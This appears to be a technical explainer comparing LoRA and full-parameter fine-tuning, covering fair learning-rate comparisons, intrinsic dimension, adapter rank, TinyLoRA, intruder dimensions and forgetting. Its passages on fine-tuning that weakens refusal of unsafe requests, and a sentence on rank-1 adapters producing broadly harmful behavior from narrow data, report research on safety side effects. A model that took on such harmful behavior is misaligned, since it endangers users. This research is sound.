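# Which behavioral traits change under low-rank and full-parameter fine-tuning

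## The two ways of updating a model, and how to compare them fairly

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller dataset to adjust its behavior. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and their customers often fine-tune the assistant again for a narrower job. This second round can have side effects. For example, training a model to answer insurance questions may also change how readily it refuses dangerous requests or how often it invents facts.

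The two main methods of fine-tuning are full fine-tuning, which lets every weight in the model change, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. LoRA is cheaper, and many people choose it for that reason alone. The choice may also affect which of a model's tendencies change, but this is harder to test than it looks.

### What the model learns from

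*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training that follows pretraining into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers to example prompts. Preference fine-tuning uses judgments about which of several answers people like better, often through a second model that predicts those judgments. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever produced correct answers. The open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025) went through all three in that order. Both LoRA and full fine-tuning can be used for any of the three.

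### What each method does to a weight matrix

Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. Call one of them W, and call it W′ after fine-tuning. The weight update is the difference, ΔW = W′ − W. Full fine-tuning places no restriction on the form of ΔW. LoRA restricts it to

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, where r is the rank. W stays frozen, and training changes only A and B, which together make up the adapter. The product BA is a sum of r pieces, each built from one column of B and one row of A, so the rank is the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change the matrix. The constant α, fixed before training, scales BA. In the usual setup, A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from the original model.

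A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries, and full fine-tuning can change each one separately. A rank-8 adapter for the same matrix has 4096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers in B and as many in A, for a total of 65,536, or one for every 256 entries in the original. The resulting ΔW is still a 4096 by 4096 matrix, and every entry may be nonzero, so a small adapter doesn't guarantee a small change in behavior. However, the low rank prevents the entries from changing independently of one another.

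LoRA mostly saves memory, since full fine-tuning has to store gradients and optimizer state for every weight. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) also estimates that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning per training pass.

### Behavioral traits and how researchers measure them

A behavioral trait here means a tendency that shows across many prompts, such as refusing, flattering or making up facts. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses "persona" for nearly the same thing, meaning a consistent pattern of behavior that a short phrase can describe. The paper measures a persona as the share of sampled answers that show the pattern.

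Refusal is the most familiar case. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) counted how many unsafe instructions a model fulfilled, using SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 440 such instructions in 44 categories. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so another language model, called a judge model, usually labels them. Knowledge and factual accuracy can be tested with benchmarks that have answer keys, which take less judgment to score.

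A more general gauge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If P(x) is the probability that the original model gives to a continuation x, and Q(x) the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to it, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)],

summed over the possible continuations. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that this divergence, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much a model forgot of its other abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relation, a correlation of 0.52 with the divergence estimated on 100 examples, and some cases in which a larger divergence did not bring more forgetting. KL divergence also has no sign. Suppose a model refuses half of some set of requests, and treat refusing and complying as the only two outcomes. Fine-tuning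 that raises refusal to 90% and fine-tuning that cuts it to 10% both give a KL divergence of about 0.51 (using natural logarithms). It can tell a researcher that behavior moved, but the trait still needs its own test.

### Why naive comparisons mislead

Fine-tuning one model by both methods with identical settings gives an unfair comparison, mainly because the methods work best at different learning rates. The learning rate sets how far the trainable weights move at each step. Thinking Machines Lab tried a range of rates for every condition it tested and found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. A fit across 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a ratio of 9.8. For runs under roughly 100 steps, the lab tentatively puts the ratio at 15. The reason in these short runs is fairly clear. LoRA starts slowly because changes in A have almost no effect on the model while B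 is still close to zero. The lab has no full explanation for the ratio of about ten in longer runs. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the work, reports matching reward curves for the two methods in a reinforcement-learning run with learning rates of 10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning.

The choice of learning rate can distort claims about safety. If both methods run at the learning rate that is best for full fine-tuning, the LoRA model will probably have learned less from the data, including any harmful behavior in it, and forgotten less of what it knew before. LoRA then looks gentler only because it has had less training. Setting LoRA's rate too high can make it look more disruptive than it is.

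The factor of ten is also a rule of thumb for one setup. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) showed that the best learning rate depends on how the adapter is initialized and how its output is scaled. If B starts random and A starts at zero, with a multiplier of 1 in place of α/r, LoRA's best rate matches full fine-tuning's. If A starts random and the multiplier stays constant as rank grows, the best rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the rank, so quadrupling the rank halves it.

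Many LoRA papers compare methods without tuning the learning rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko et al., 2026) reviewed 64 papers that propose improved versions of LoRA and found that fewer than 30% tuned the learning rate, while 46 presented results at a fixed one. With tuned rates, the best scores for plain LoRA and nine of its variants were within 1–2% of each other. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows how a fixed rate can mislead. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, one variant beat plain LoRA by 64.06 to 52.82 on a test of grade-school mathematics, but across the full range of rates, plain LoRA reached a higher peak than most variants. Both papers compare LoRA with its variants, but the same error can affect comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

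Following the ten-to-one rule does not ensure a fair comparison either. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow a branching travel-booking procedure, using a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning and 2×10⁻⁴ for LoRA. On a five-point scale of task success, full fine-tuning scored 4.11 and LoRA scored between 2.10 and 2.54, depending on rank. They tried only one LoRA rate, which they defend by noting that LoRA's loss on held-out data had already reached its minimum by the third pass through the data. This shows that the run had finished learning at that rate, but another rate might have produced a better result. LoRA's scores also fell as rank rose from 32 to 128 with the multiplier α/r fixed at 2. According to Chen and colleagues' analysis, higher ranks need lower rates in this setup, so the rate may have been too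 high at the higher ranks. Some of the large gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning may well be real, but measuring how much would require a search over rates.

Giving both methods the same number of steps raises a similar problem. A fair comparison needs to equalize training strength, meaning how far a run has taught the behavior in its training data, which depends on learning rate, number of steps and rank together. Batch size, the number of examples per step, also matters, because Thinking Machines Lab found that large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning in some settings. One remedy is to tune each method separately. Another is to choose models that show the taught behavior at the same rate, as Mukherjee and colleagues do in part of their work, and then compare their side effects. A matched comparison is a test of both methods on the same model and data that takes at least one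 of these precautions.

Adapters may also cover only part of the model. A language model's attention matrices carry information between positions in a text, while its feed-forward matrices process each position separately and hold most of the weights. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many later papers did the same. Thinking Machines Lab found that this works poorly even when the adapters are of similar size. A rank-256 adapter on attention, with 0.25 billion trainable parameters, did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward matrices, with 0.24 billion. An experiment that compares attention-only LoRA with full fine-tuning therefore varies both the rank of the update and which matrices are trained.

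Random variation between runs also complicates the comparison. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Llama model on the same harmless data five times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. After four passes through the data, the share of unsafe requests the model fulfilled was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. All five runs used LoRA, so comparing a single run of each method could easily show a nine-point difference caused only by the seed.

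Judges add their own variation. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) reworded only the judge's instructions, keeping the answers and the judge model fixed, and one model's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are worse at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance than at spotting explicit violence, and that they sometimes change their verdict when an answer is paraphrased. If one update method shifts a model's style more than the other does, a judge may therefore score that difference as a change in safety. Dennis and colleagues scored everything again with a second judge. Full fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout, but LoRA's task success at rank 16 rose from 2.50 to 3.69 under the second judge.

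### A comparison that changed when the learning rate did

In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more careful comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning to date. They trained a matched pair of 400-million-parameter models on 29,095 labelled prompts to classify users' prompts as safe or unsafe. One model was an encoder, which reads a whole text at once, and the other was a decoder, which reads from left to right and can generate text. They applied LoRA at rank 16 to every attention and feed-forward matrix, training about one fiftieth as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

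The main test used the encoder, with 15 seeds per method and 1,709 test prompts. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on safe prompts and its accuracy on unsafe prompts. Before any run, the team set an equivalence margin of ±2 percentage points. The methods would count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lay inside that margin. This is stricter than failing to find a significant difference, which can happen just because an experiment is small or noisy.

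| Learning rates (LoRA; full) | LoRA | Full | Full minus LoRA | 90% interval | Verdict at ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset: 2×10⁻⁴; 2×10⁻⁵ | 82.57% | 84.63% | +2.06 | 1.17 to 2.95 | Inconclusive |
| Retuned: 5×10⁻⁵; 5×10⁻⁶ | 84.45% | 84.07% | −0.37 | −0.75 to 0.00 | Equivalent |

The preset learning rates came from earlier research and followed the ten-to-one rule. At those rates, full fine-tuning scored higher, and ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run. The team then tried six rates for each method, with five seeds at each, and scored them on a separate set of prompts. Both methods did best at a quarter of their preset rate, which kept the ten-to-one ratio. LoRA was far more sensitive to a poorly chosen rate. At its preset rate it scored 3.4 points below its best, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 below its best. With 15 seeds per method at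 the new rates, the two methods were equivalent, even at a margin of 1 point, and the standard deviation across LoRA's seeds fell from 1.99 points to 0.65.

The evidence for this result is limited. The team did not run the same search for the decoder, where full fine-tuning led by 2.65 to 2.75 points at the preset rates when the models trained on labels alone. Labelling prompts is also a much simpler behavior than conversation. Measuring traits may also require more seeds than measuring accuracy. Among the decoders that wrote out their verdicts, the share of harmless prompts flagged as unsafe varied by 13 to 18 points across seeds, while accuracy varied by about 1.5.

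A real gap can remain between the two methods even after each is tuned. In *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026), a small image model trained at each method's best learning rate still did slightly worse under rank-128 LoRA than under full fine-tuning in nine of ten fresh seeds, and the difference failed the paper's equivalence test.

### A checklist for a matched comparison

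1. Both methods start from the same model and use the same data and test items, and the adapter covers all the large matrices, feed-forward as well as attention.
2. The same search sets each method's learning rate, on data kept apart from the final test, and is wide enough that the best rate does not sit at its edge.
3. Both models have learned the target behavior to a similar degree before anyone compares side effects.
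4. Each method has several seeds, and the spread between them appears beside the average.
5. One judge with one set of instructions scores both methods, and a second judge or wording confirms the direction of the result.
6. A claim that the methods are equivalent rests on a margin fixed in advance.

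## How many parameters a behavior needs

LoRA relies on fine-tuning being able to succeed while training far fewer parameters than the model has. Researchers had evidence for this before LoRA existed, and later work has reduced the number to a handful. Most of these experiments measure only whether a small update can reach a target score, not what side effects it has.

### Intrinsic dimension

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, proposed a way to count how many adjustable numbers a task needs. Put all D weights of a network into one long list, θ, with starting values θ₀. Generate a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and never train it. Then train only a short list z of d numbers, and compute the weights from it:

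θ = θ₀ + Pz.

At the start z is zero, so the network begins at θ₀. Changing one number in z moves all D weights in fixed proportions set by P. The experimenter repeats the training with larger and larger d until the network reaches 90% of the score that ordinary training achieves. The smallest d that reaches this threshold is the measured intrinsic dimension.

A toy problem from the paper shows why d can be small. A list of 1,000 numbers is split into ten groups of 100, and the first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten conditions leave a 990-dimensional space of solutions, so the intrinsic dimension is 1,000 − 990 = 10.

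The 90% threshold is a practical choice, because Li and colleagues found that a 100% threshold gave unstable results, with tiny differences in accuracy moving the crossing point a long way. But a network can reach 90% of the fully trained score with much less than 90% of the improvement from training. If full training reaches 85% accuracy, the target is 0.9 × 85% = 76.5%. On a yes-or-no task with balanced classes, guessing gives 50%, so a network at the threshold has made only about 76% of the improvement.

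Learning a rule that covers many cases takes far fewer trainable numbers than memorizing unrelated facts. Li and colleagues found that training 750 numbers was enough for a network with 199,210 weights to learn to classify handwritten digits. When they shuffled the labels at random, so that the network had to memorize each of 50,000 answers, it needed about 190,000 numbers, or 3.8 per label. They also varied the width and depth of the digit classifiers. The largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest, but the count of numbers needed, called the intrinsic dimension, varied by a factor of only 1.33.

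Those networks started from random weights. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pretrained language models. They replaced the plain random matrix with a structured one, because storing a plain one for RoBERTa-Large at d = 1,000 would have taken 1.42 terabytes. They also used a few of the d numbers to scale each layer separately. The table gives the results for two tasks: judging whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC, about 3,700 training examples) and judging whether two questions do (QQP, about 363,000).

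| Model | Numbers needed for MRPC | Numbers needed for QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

Larger models tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension, meaning they needed fewer trainable parameters to learn a task, and the trend held across a wider set of model families. Those models were also pretrained differently, so size may not explain all of it. In a cleaner experiment, the researchers pretrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell as pretraining went on. They interpret this to mean that the model learns most of what a task requires during pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to add a small amount of information.

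These counts are rough, and the true minimum could be lower, because a random subspace may miss solutions that a better-chosen one would contain. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that the measured value also depends on the optimizer and on how close to full performance the experimenter requires. In its experiments, pruning a network to its largest weights and retraining those weights often reached a low loss with fewer trainable parameters than random subspaces needed.

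### Random subspaces and low-rank matrices

The designers of LoRA drew on these results. They hypothesized that the change in a weight matrix during adaptation has a low "intrinsic rank", as *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes it. This hypothesis is an analogy with intrinsic dimension and doesn't follow from it, because a random subspace and a low-rank matrix restrict training in different ways.

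In a random subspace with d = 1, training a 4096 by 4096 matrix sets only one number, the distance to move along a fixed random matrix, yet the resulting update almost certainly has the full rank of 4096. A rank-1 adapter for the same matrix has 8,192 trainable numbers, but its update never has a rank above 1. LoRA limits how many directions the update to each matrix can have but lets training choose them, whereas in a random subspace the directions are fixed at random and training sets only the distance along each. A behavior that needs only 200 numbers in a random subspace may therefore still need a high-rank update, and a behavior that a rank-1 adapter can teach may need many thousands of random directions.

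Recent work sometimes conflates intrinsic dimension with the adapter size a task needs. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) estimates intrinsic dimension on Google's Gemma 3 models by training LoRA adapters of many sizes, from rank 1 on two kinds of attention matrix up to full rank everywhere. This is a sensible way to measure how large an adapter a task needs, but the results can't be compared with those of Li and colleagues.

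### How much rank supervised fine-tuning needs

Thinking Machines Lab tested how low LoRA's rank can be before the model learns less well. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, using the best learning rate for each. The supervised runs made one pass through Tulu 3, a collection of instructions and answers, and through part of OpenThoughts3, a reasoning dataset. The lab measured log loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word).

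High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curves. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first and then fell behind, with the lowest ranks falling behind soonest. The lab's explanation is that an adapter keeps pace until it runs out of capacity, then learns more slowly.

The lab cites two figures that help estimate where this happens. Neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a typical training text carries about 1 bit per token that the model could not already predict. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, so it could memorize about 6 million tokens. Learning general patterns takes less capacity than memorizing, so an adapter can usually handle more data than this estimate suggests. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, saw a similar limit when it trained models to write clinical notes. At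 30,000 examples, or about 30 million tokens of output, adapters of ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning, while those of rank 8 and above still matched it.

Limited capacity does not explain every gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab trained on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3 and found that raising the rank did not reduce LoRA's extra loss at large batch sizes. The lab suspects that training a product of two matrices is harder than training one matrix directly. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* provides some support for this in small image models. Full fine-tuning performed better even when the LoRA adapters had more trainable parameters than the matrices they modified, and LoRA matched it only at a rank of about four times the model's width.

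Thinking Machines Lab also found that adapting the attention matrices added nothing once the feed-forward matrices had adapters. This was true in both an ordinary model and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward matrices for each token. One possible reason attention-only adapters are weak is that they leave out the matrices with the most weights. A token's gradient is the list of small weight changes that would most improve its prediction. Early in fine-tuning, the effect of learning one token on the prediction of another depends roughly on how much their gradients overlap. The matrices with the most weights contribute most to that overlap, so leaving them out changes what the model learns from each example.

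A learning rate that is too low can also look like a lack of capacity. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) measured the share of two-step problems that a model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Full fine-tuning scored 20.4%, while rank-32 LoRA at the same learning rate scored 4.8%. At four times that rate, two LoRA runs scored 17.4% and 17.8%, within the spread of repeated full fine-tuning runs (18.3% on average, plus or minus 3.0).

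### Why reinforcement learning may need less

Thinking Machines Lab found that in reinforcement learning, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning even at rank 1, within the noise of such runs. The lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and harder math problems (MATH), using a policy-gradient method, which makes the model's better-than-average attempts at each problem more likely. It chose Llama because the pretraining data for Qwen models included material that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B, adapters of several ranks again matched full fine-tuning, including on problems from AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Under both methods, the model's written reasoning grew longer, with more backtracking and checking of its own work.

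The lab had expected this result from an argument about information. Supervised fine-tuning supplies a correct answer for every token. In a policy-gradient run, each episode (one attempt at a problem) ends with a single reward, and a reward that can only be right or wrong carries at most 1 bit. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each:

10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits.

A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, or nearly ten for each bit. The lab made the same calculation for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. That makes about 5.3 million episodes, which provided at most 5.3 million bits. The lab predicted that a low-rank adapter could reproduce this training.

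The argument can be made more exact. The update from one episode is G = S × Adv. Here S is the gradient of the log probability of the model's own answer, and Adv, the advantage, is how far the reward was above or below average. Let R be the rule that assigns rewards. Given everything that happened earlier in training, S does not depend on R, so anything the update reveals about R must come through the advantage:

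I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv).

The left side is the information the update carries about the reward rule, and H(Adv) is the entropy of the advantage, a measure of how unpredictable it is. If the advantage can take B different values, its entropy is at most log₂ B bits, so at most 1 bit when B = 2.

This bound limits how much the model can learn about what earns a reward, but not how much the model can change. S depends on every token of the sampled answer, which may be thousands of tokens long, so an update can shift behavior in ways unrelated to the reward. The argument applies only to policy-gradient methods with one reward per episode. Even with enough capacity, training may not find a solution.

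Later results mostly support parity in reinforcement learning, though few test rank 1. The matching reward curves in Hugging Face's guide came from a rank-1 adapter on a 3-billion-parameter model over 500 steps, and they measure only reward on the training problems, not other behavior. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning when training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on human preferences. *SRPO* (2026), which proposes a method for long reasoning tasks, reports that rank-128 LoRA reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on AIME 2024. Full fine-tuning scored 73.3%, so the gap was about 1.6 points, or half a problem on a 30-problem test. The one-bit argument does not apply to *SRPO*, because its method gives the model feedback on every token. The paper suggests that richer feedback suits low-rank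 updates better, nearly the opposite of Thinking Machines Lab's reasoning.

The main evidence against the claim that rank-1 LoRA matches full fine-tuning comes from Yin and colleagues. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with reinforcement learning and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 40.5% before this training, 44.9% after full fine-tuning, 42.5% after rank-32 LoRA and 40.5% after rank-1 LoRA, so rank 1 gave no average improvement. They concluded that reinforcement learning needs a minimum amount of adapter capacity.

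However, every method in the main comparison used the same learning rate, 10⁻⁵. LoRA was also tested at a lower rate but not a higher one, so the rank-1 adapter may have had too little training. Rank 16 scored 43.9%, higher than rank 32, which suggests that chance can move these averages by a point or more. The result is a reason to be cautious about rank 1, especially in small models, but it is not a matched comparison.

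### Training a handful of numbers

Even a rank-1 adapter has millions of parameters when it covers every matrix in a large model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA to go much lower. It starts from a singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into rank-1 pieces ordered by strength. TinyLoRA takes the strongest two pieces and recombines them:

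W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U and V hold the directions of the two pieces, Σ holds their strengths, and each P is a fixed random 2 by 2 matrix. Training changes only the u numbers v₁ to vᵤ, and all the matrices in the model can share them. TinyLoRA thus combines both kinds of restriction, because the update to each matrix has a rank of at most 2 and lies in a random subspace within that limit.

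Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes), and 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning with the same parameter counts reached 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues attribute this gap to the training signal: the reward reflects what matters for success, while supervised training has to fit every detail of the example answers, relevant or not. They tried seven learning rates at each size and averaged the results over three seeds. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, as in the earlier work on intrinsic dimension.

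The size of the improvement is less certain. Morris and colleagues give the model's GSM8K score before training as 76% in their text but as 88.2% in a table that takes it from earlier work. If the score was 88.2%, training 13 numbers added only about 3 points. The untrained model averaged 40.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, a figure also taken from earlier work. Training 13 numbers raised the average to 50.1% and training 196 raised it to 53.2%, about 66% and 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2%.

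*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models. Training four parameters with reinforcement learning raised the base Qwen2.5-7B model's accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem math test, by 6.9 points. The gain was 16.9 points with 256 parameters and 28.5 with ordinary rank-32 LoRA. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points with up to four parameters. The instruction-tuned Qwen model gained little however many parameters were trained, only 2.9 points even with ordinary LoRA. This suggests that the large gains Morris and colleagues reported for it depend partly on a low starting score.

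The search method mattered too. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried Bayesian optimization, which tests whole settings of the adapter and uses the results to choose which to try next. It raised the base Qwen model's MATH-500 accuracy by 7.1 points with two trained numbers, compared with 2.2 points for reinforcement learning. A failure at some parameter count may therefore mean only that the optimizer missed a solution.

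Morris and colleagues suggest that training so few parameters helps because the model already has the knowledge to solve the problems, and training only has to change its style, for example by making its answers longer. Qwen's pretraining may also have included similar problems. In their experiments, Llama models typically needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to reach the same performance, and all of the tests were in mathematics. These results give little reason to expect that training 13 parameters could teach a model new facts or an unfamiliar procedure.

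### A matching score does not mean matching side effects

All of these experiments test whether a restricted update can reach a target score. They do not show that restricted and unrestricted updates change the rest of a model's behavior in the same way. The toy problem with ten sums shows how both kinds of update can reach the same score but affect other behavior differently.

Suppose all 1,000 numbers start at zero. Gradient descent on the whole list raises every entry in the first group to 0.01, every entry in the second to 0.02, and so on, which is the solution closest to the starting point. A random ten-dimensional subspace will almost always contain exactly one solution, and its entries will be uneven. Both solutions meet all ten conditions, but they will generally differ in any other quantity that depends on the individual entries, such as the difference between the first two. The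 subspace solution also lies farther from the start, even though training adjusted only ten numbers to find it. Language models are far more complicated, but they also have many weight settings that give the same score on a task, and LoRA and full fine-tuning may arrive at different ones.

Thinking Machines Lab's experiments measured loss, reward, competition scores and the length of the model's reasoning, but not whether the two methods had different effects on refusal, honesty or older knowledge. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) goes further than its evidence allows when it concludes that a tiny adapter "captures the entire distributional change". It trained rank-32 attention-only adapters to imitate models that had been through reinforcement learning, and the adapters matched those models' accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K. Models can agree on both scores and still differ in everything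 else they write.

Even on the task it was trained for, a model with lower loss can behave worse. In the travel-booking experiment by Dennis and colleagues, LoRA's lowest average loss on held-out conversations was 0.81, compared with 0.89 for full fine-tuning, yet LoRA followed the procedure much less reliably. They think the LoRA model had learned the wording of the conversations more precisely without learning to track its place in the procedure. The untuned learning rate may also have contributed to the difference in reliability.

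A small update can have broad effects. Training rank-1 adapters has made models refuse harmful requests, and has also produced broadly harmful behavior from narrow training data.

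## What each method changes inside the model

LoRA and full fine-tuning produce clearly different changes in a model's weight matrices. Researchers have also looked for differences in the activations, the numbers a model computes at each position as it processes a text. It is less certain how much the weight differences affect behavior, and most of the direct evidence concerns forgetting.

### Singular values and stable rank

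A singular value decomposition, which TinyLoRA also uses, splits a matrix M into rank-1 pieces:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. It multiplies the amount of the input that lies along v by σ and adds the result to the output along u. The directions are the singular vectors, and the strengths are the singular values, listed from largest to smallest. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions.

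A weight update ΔW has such a decomposition too. Its rank is the number of nonzero singular values, which counts a tiny value the same as a huge one. The stable rank corrects for this:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁².

Suppose two updates each have 100 nonzero singular values. In the first update, all of them equal 1, so the stable rank is 100. In the second, one equals 10 and the other 99 equal 1, so the stable rank is only (100 + 99)/100 = 1.99, because one direction outweighs all the rest. The stable rank never exceeds the ordinary rank, so a rank-8 adapter can't have a stable rank above 8. In full fine-tuning, only the size of the matrix limits the stable rank, though the updates may still concentrate in a few directions.

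### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. They use the term "intruder dimension" for a strong singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix that resembles none of the original ones. Their measure of resemblance is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Formally, a singular vector yⱼ of W′ is an intruder dimension if

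maxᵢ cos(yⱼ, xᵢ) < ε,

where the xᵢ are all the singular vectors of W, and ε is a threshold that the researcher chooses. The counting procedure is short:

1. Decompose both W and W′.
2. Take the k strongest singular vectors of W′ (k is 10 in the main tests).
3. For each one, find its highest cosine similarity with any singular vector of W.
4. If even the highest is below ε, count the vector as an intruder.
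5. Repeat for every weight matrix and add up the counts.

*Beyond LoRA* (2026) uses the absolute value of the cosine in its test. This matters because flipping the signs of u and v together leaves a piece unchanged, so the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.

An intruder dimension can be an even blend of the original vectors, so it can lie within the space they span. In 4,096 dimensions, an equal mix of 4,096 perpendicular vectors has a cosine similarity of only 1/√4096 = 1/64 with each of them, even though they span the whole space.

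The test can also produce false positives. If four singular values of W are nearly equal, a tiny update can replace their singular vectors with even mixtures of the four. Each mixture has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each old vector, so all four count as intruders at ε = 0.6, even though they span the same subspace as before. *VeFA* (2025) gives an alternative definition that compares whole subspaces, so it doesn't depend on how individual vectors mix.

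Shuttleworth and colleagues used both methods to fine-tune RoBERTa-base, a small encoder, on six classification tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also compared the methods in LLaMA2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on mathematics or code, and in LLaMA-7B models trained to follow instructions. LoRA produced intruders in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16 and in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9, where the test is easy to meet. It mostly made small changes to the existing singular vectors and values.

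High rank can remove the difference between the two methods, depending on the multiplier α/r. A rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics with α set to twice the rank had no intruders and looked much like full fine-tuning. But when α was fixed at 8, adapters of every rank had intruders, even at very high ranks.

### Forgetting

Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting in RoBERTa by its loss on a sample of its pretraining text, and in LLaMA2-7B by its average score on three benchmarks unrelated to the new task. LoRA generally forgot less than full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues had found the same, but their LoRA models had also learned less of the new task. The RoBERTa models help to separate forgetting from learning, because LoRA and full fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new tasks. On four of the six tasks, every LoRA model came within about 1.1 percentage points of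 full fine-tuning. On the other two, which tested commonsense, the rank-64 adapter fell 3.3 and 3.7 points behind.

LoRA's advantage depends on its settings. Rank-8 adapters trained at different learning rates on one RoBERTa task had similar accuracy after five passes through the data, but very different numbers of intruders. At the highest learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Setting α to 8 also caused much more forgetting than setting it to twice the rank, although task performance was equivalent. A developer who looks only at task accuracy would miss both problems.

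In the learning-rate experiment, the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.97. For the LLaMA2-7B models it was 0.59. Neither set of models showed a significant correlation between intruders and task accuracy. These correlations don't prove that intruders cause forgetting, since a high learning rate could cause both separately. To test for a causal link, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the strength of the top intruder in each matrix after training:

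W_new = W + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ,

where σuvᵀ is the intruder's piece of the fine-tuned matrix. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. The table shows some of the results, as percentage changes from the unaltered fine-tuned model.

| Model and task | LoRA rank | λ | Task accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
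| RoBERTa, sentence entailment | 1 | 0.1 | −18.7% | −13.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.5 | +1.8% | −25.2% |
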